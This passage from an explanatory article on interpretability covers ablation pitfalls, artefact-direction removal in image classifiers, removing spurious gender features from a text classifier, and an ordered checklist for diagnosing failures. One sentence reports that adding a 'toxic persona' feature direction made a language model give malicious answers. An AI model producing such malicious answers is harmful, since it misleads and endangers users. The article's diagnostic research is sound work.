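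It is also unclear how the model failed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the expected name as wrong and did not list the model's wrong answers. The model may have chosen the wrong person, or it may have started a phrase such as "the driver", which would be a reasonable continuation of "gave the keys to". These two failures would need different explanations.

### What a failed ablation leaves open

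The ablation shows only that removing this one feature at the eighth layer does not repair the answers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the fault may lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several features. The second possibility is plausible because each of the ten top-ranked features had an effect size of at least 2.66. If they all carry information about the same word, that information would still be present in the other nine after one is removed.

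Accuracy can also hide a partial effect. If the model scores a wrong word far above the right name, an ablation might halve the gap without changing the answer. Recording both scores would reveal this.

Other parts of a model can make a component look less important in an ablation than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied components they call counterweights, which oppose another component's signal during normal operation. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 1. If the analyst removes the neuron's signal, the opposition disappears too, so the score falls by only 3, from 3 to 0, although the neuron had contributed 4.

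Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights in four language models. They also studied GPT-2 small on the task used in the audit. Seven of the ten attention heads their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the change in the signal, and all seven were counterweights.

They also show that setting a neuron to zero does not always remove its signal. They compare a true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. Let *a* be a neuron's activation on one statement, *a*′ its activation on the other and *m* the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value *v* gives a dose of

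*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/(*a*′ − *a*).

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if it takes the other statement's activation. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, gives a dose of 0 on both statements and removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes past the false statement's activation, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles the original signal. An analyst should therefore try several replacement values before concluding that a neuron doesn't matter.

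An ablation can also have no effect because the feature was already inactive. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched the features of two sparse autoencoders to 22 known features by similarity. For the worse autoencoder, 17 of the ablations had exactly zero effect because the matched feature was never active when the known one was present. One of these pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Inactivity does not explain the GPT-2 result, since the "cryptographic keys" feature was strongly active on the prompts used.

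A drop in accuracy after ablation needs a control, because removing almost anything can damage a network. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating hidden-state units associated with syntax lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but under ordinary conditions, ablating random units lowered it about as much. The difference was clearer for other neurons, where ablating the selected ones lowered accuracy by about 3% and ablating random ones lowered it by less than 1%.

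*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares each ablation with removing a random set of the same number of features. It also requires the ablation to affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

Even a successful repair does not show how the failure normally arises. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) transplanted internal activity from a working state into language models that had lost a skill involving digits. This restored the skill in 19 of 30 cases for the smaller model. The paper interprets the result as evidence of what the transplant can do, not of how the model failed. It also notes that unsuccessful searches rule out only the interventions tried and do not prove that the fault is spread throughout the network.

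### Removing artefacts from image classifiers

Some interventions have supported the original diagnosis. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, looked for artefacts, irrelevant details that image classifiers use as shortcuts. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Their projection method, P-ClArC, removes an artefact's direction as follows:

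1. Collect images with and without the artefact and record one layer's activation vectors.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Let **v** be the direction perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1.
3. Let **z** be the average activation vector of the images without the artefact. Replace each activation vector **a** with **a** − (**v** · **a** − **v** · **z**)**v**.

The last step gives every image the same component along **v** and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, let **v** be [0.6, 0.8], the image's activations **a** be [5, 5] and the reference **z** be [1, 3]. Their components along **v** are 7 and 3, so the method subtracts 4**v** from **a** and obtains [2.6, 1.8].

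Anders and colleagues tested this on planted errors. They trained digit classifiers on data in which 20% of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour, then applied that colour to the test images. Removing the colour's direction made the networks more accurate on the coloured digits, while removing a random direction made them much less accurate. The improvement therefore depended on which direction was removed.

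Anders and colleagues also studied a naturally occurring artefact. In a collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids appear only beside benign moles, so a network that relies on them could mistake a cancer for a benign mole. They estimated the band-aid direction in several layers, added it to the activations of all images, then applied the projection. The table shows the average probabilities the network gave to each image's true class and to "benign mole". The two averages do not add up to 1 because some of the images show benign moles.

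| Activations | True class | Benign mole |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Input layer, direction added | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Input layer, then projected | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Layer 4, direction added | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Layer 4, then projected | 0.96 | 0.52 |

At layer 4, adding the direction made the network favour "benign mole", as expected if the network uses band-aids as a sign of that class. At the input layer, adding the direction lowered both probabilities, so the direction did not represent the artefact correctly. The projection still reversed most of the damage. Reversing an artificial addition is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the artefact correctly, and the effect of adding the direction is more informative.

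The evidence from real band-aids is more limited. Heatmaps for three photographs showed that projection at layer 10 made the network rely less on the band-aid and more on the mole. Anders and colleagues did not report how often the projection corrected a diagnosis.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. A network that classified faces by gender became less accurate overall after the direction for shirt collars was removed. The direction seems to have included other features common in the pictures of men, such as uncovered ears. But a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a repair has failed. If the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, a network that stops using it will probably score lower.

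*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) separates these effects by testing on images with and without a planted timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction helped slightly on images with the timestamp but significantly lowered accuracy on those without. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) tries to limit this loss by removing a direction only when an input meets a chosen condition. Delzer and Bender add that projection can make the model assign many images to one class, so the later layers usually need further training.

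### Removing many features at once

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) provides stronger evidence from a text classifier. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted every training label. They then tested it on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

They looked for features that affected the classifier's answer, rather than comparing failures with successes, and found 67. After reading texts that activated each one, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women, and removed all 55 at once. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the answers match the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

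| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers chose the features without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, so the improvement on those groups was a real test of their diagnosis. They chose the 55 neurons using the balanced data, which should have been an advantage, but removing those neurons helped less than removing the features. The result comes from a small language model and an unusually strong shortcut. Weaker shortcuts may be harder to separate from useful information.

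Removing 55 features together also avoids the main weakness of the GPT-2 ablation, which left any related features in place. Wang and colleagues provide a different kind of support by showing that adding the direction of the "toxic persona" feature produced malicious answers and subtracting it reduced them.

### An order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can show that a more elaborate experiment would be testing the wrong idea.

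1. **Change the input.** Replace "the keys" with "the book", or edit the mesh out of the photograph, and leave everything else alone. If the failure remains, the suspected property is probably not necessary for it.
2. **Repeat the comparison within similar inputs.** Compare failures with successes that share the property. Then leave out any word or subgroup that dominates the failures, and repeat the analysis on new data.
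3. **Choose what to test by its effect on the output.** Use gradients to find promising neurons or features, and check that they are active on the failing inputs.
4. **Ablate them, with a random control.** Remove an equally large random set for comparison. Record the scores of the right and wrong answers as well as the accuracy, and run the same ablation on successful inputs.
5. **If nothing changes, widen the search.** Try other replacement values, remove related features together, and patch in activity from a matched success at earlier layers.
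6. **Try to produce the failure.** Add the suspected activity to successful inputs and see whether the network makes the same error, rather than just any error.
7. **Test the repair on new inputs.** Include some with the suspected property and some without it, so that any damage to normal performance is visible.
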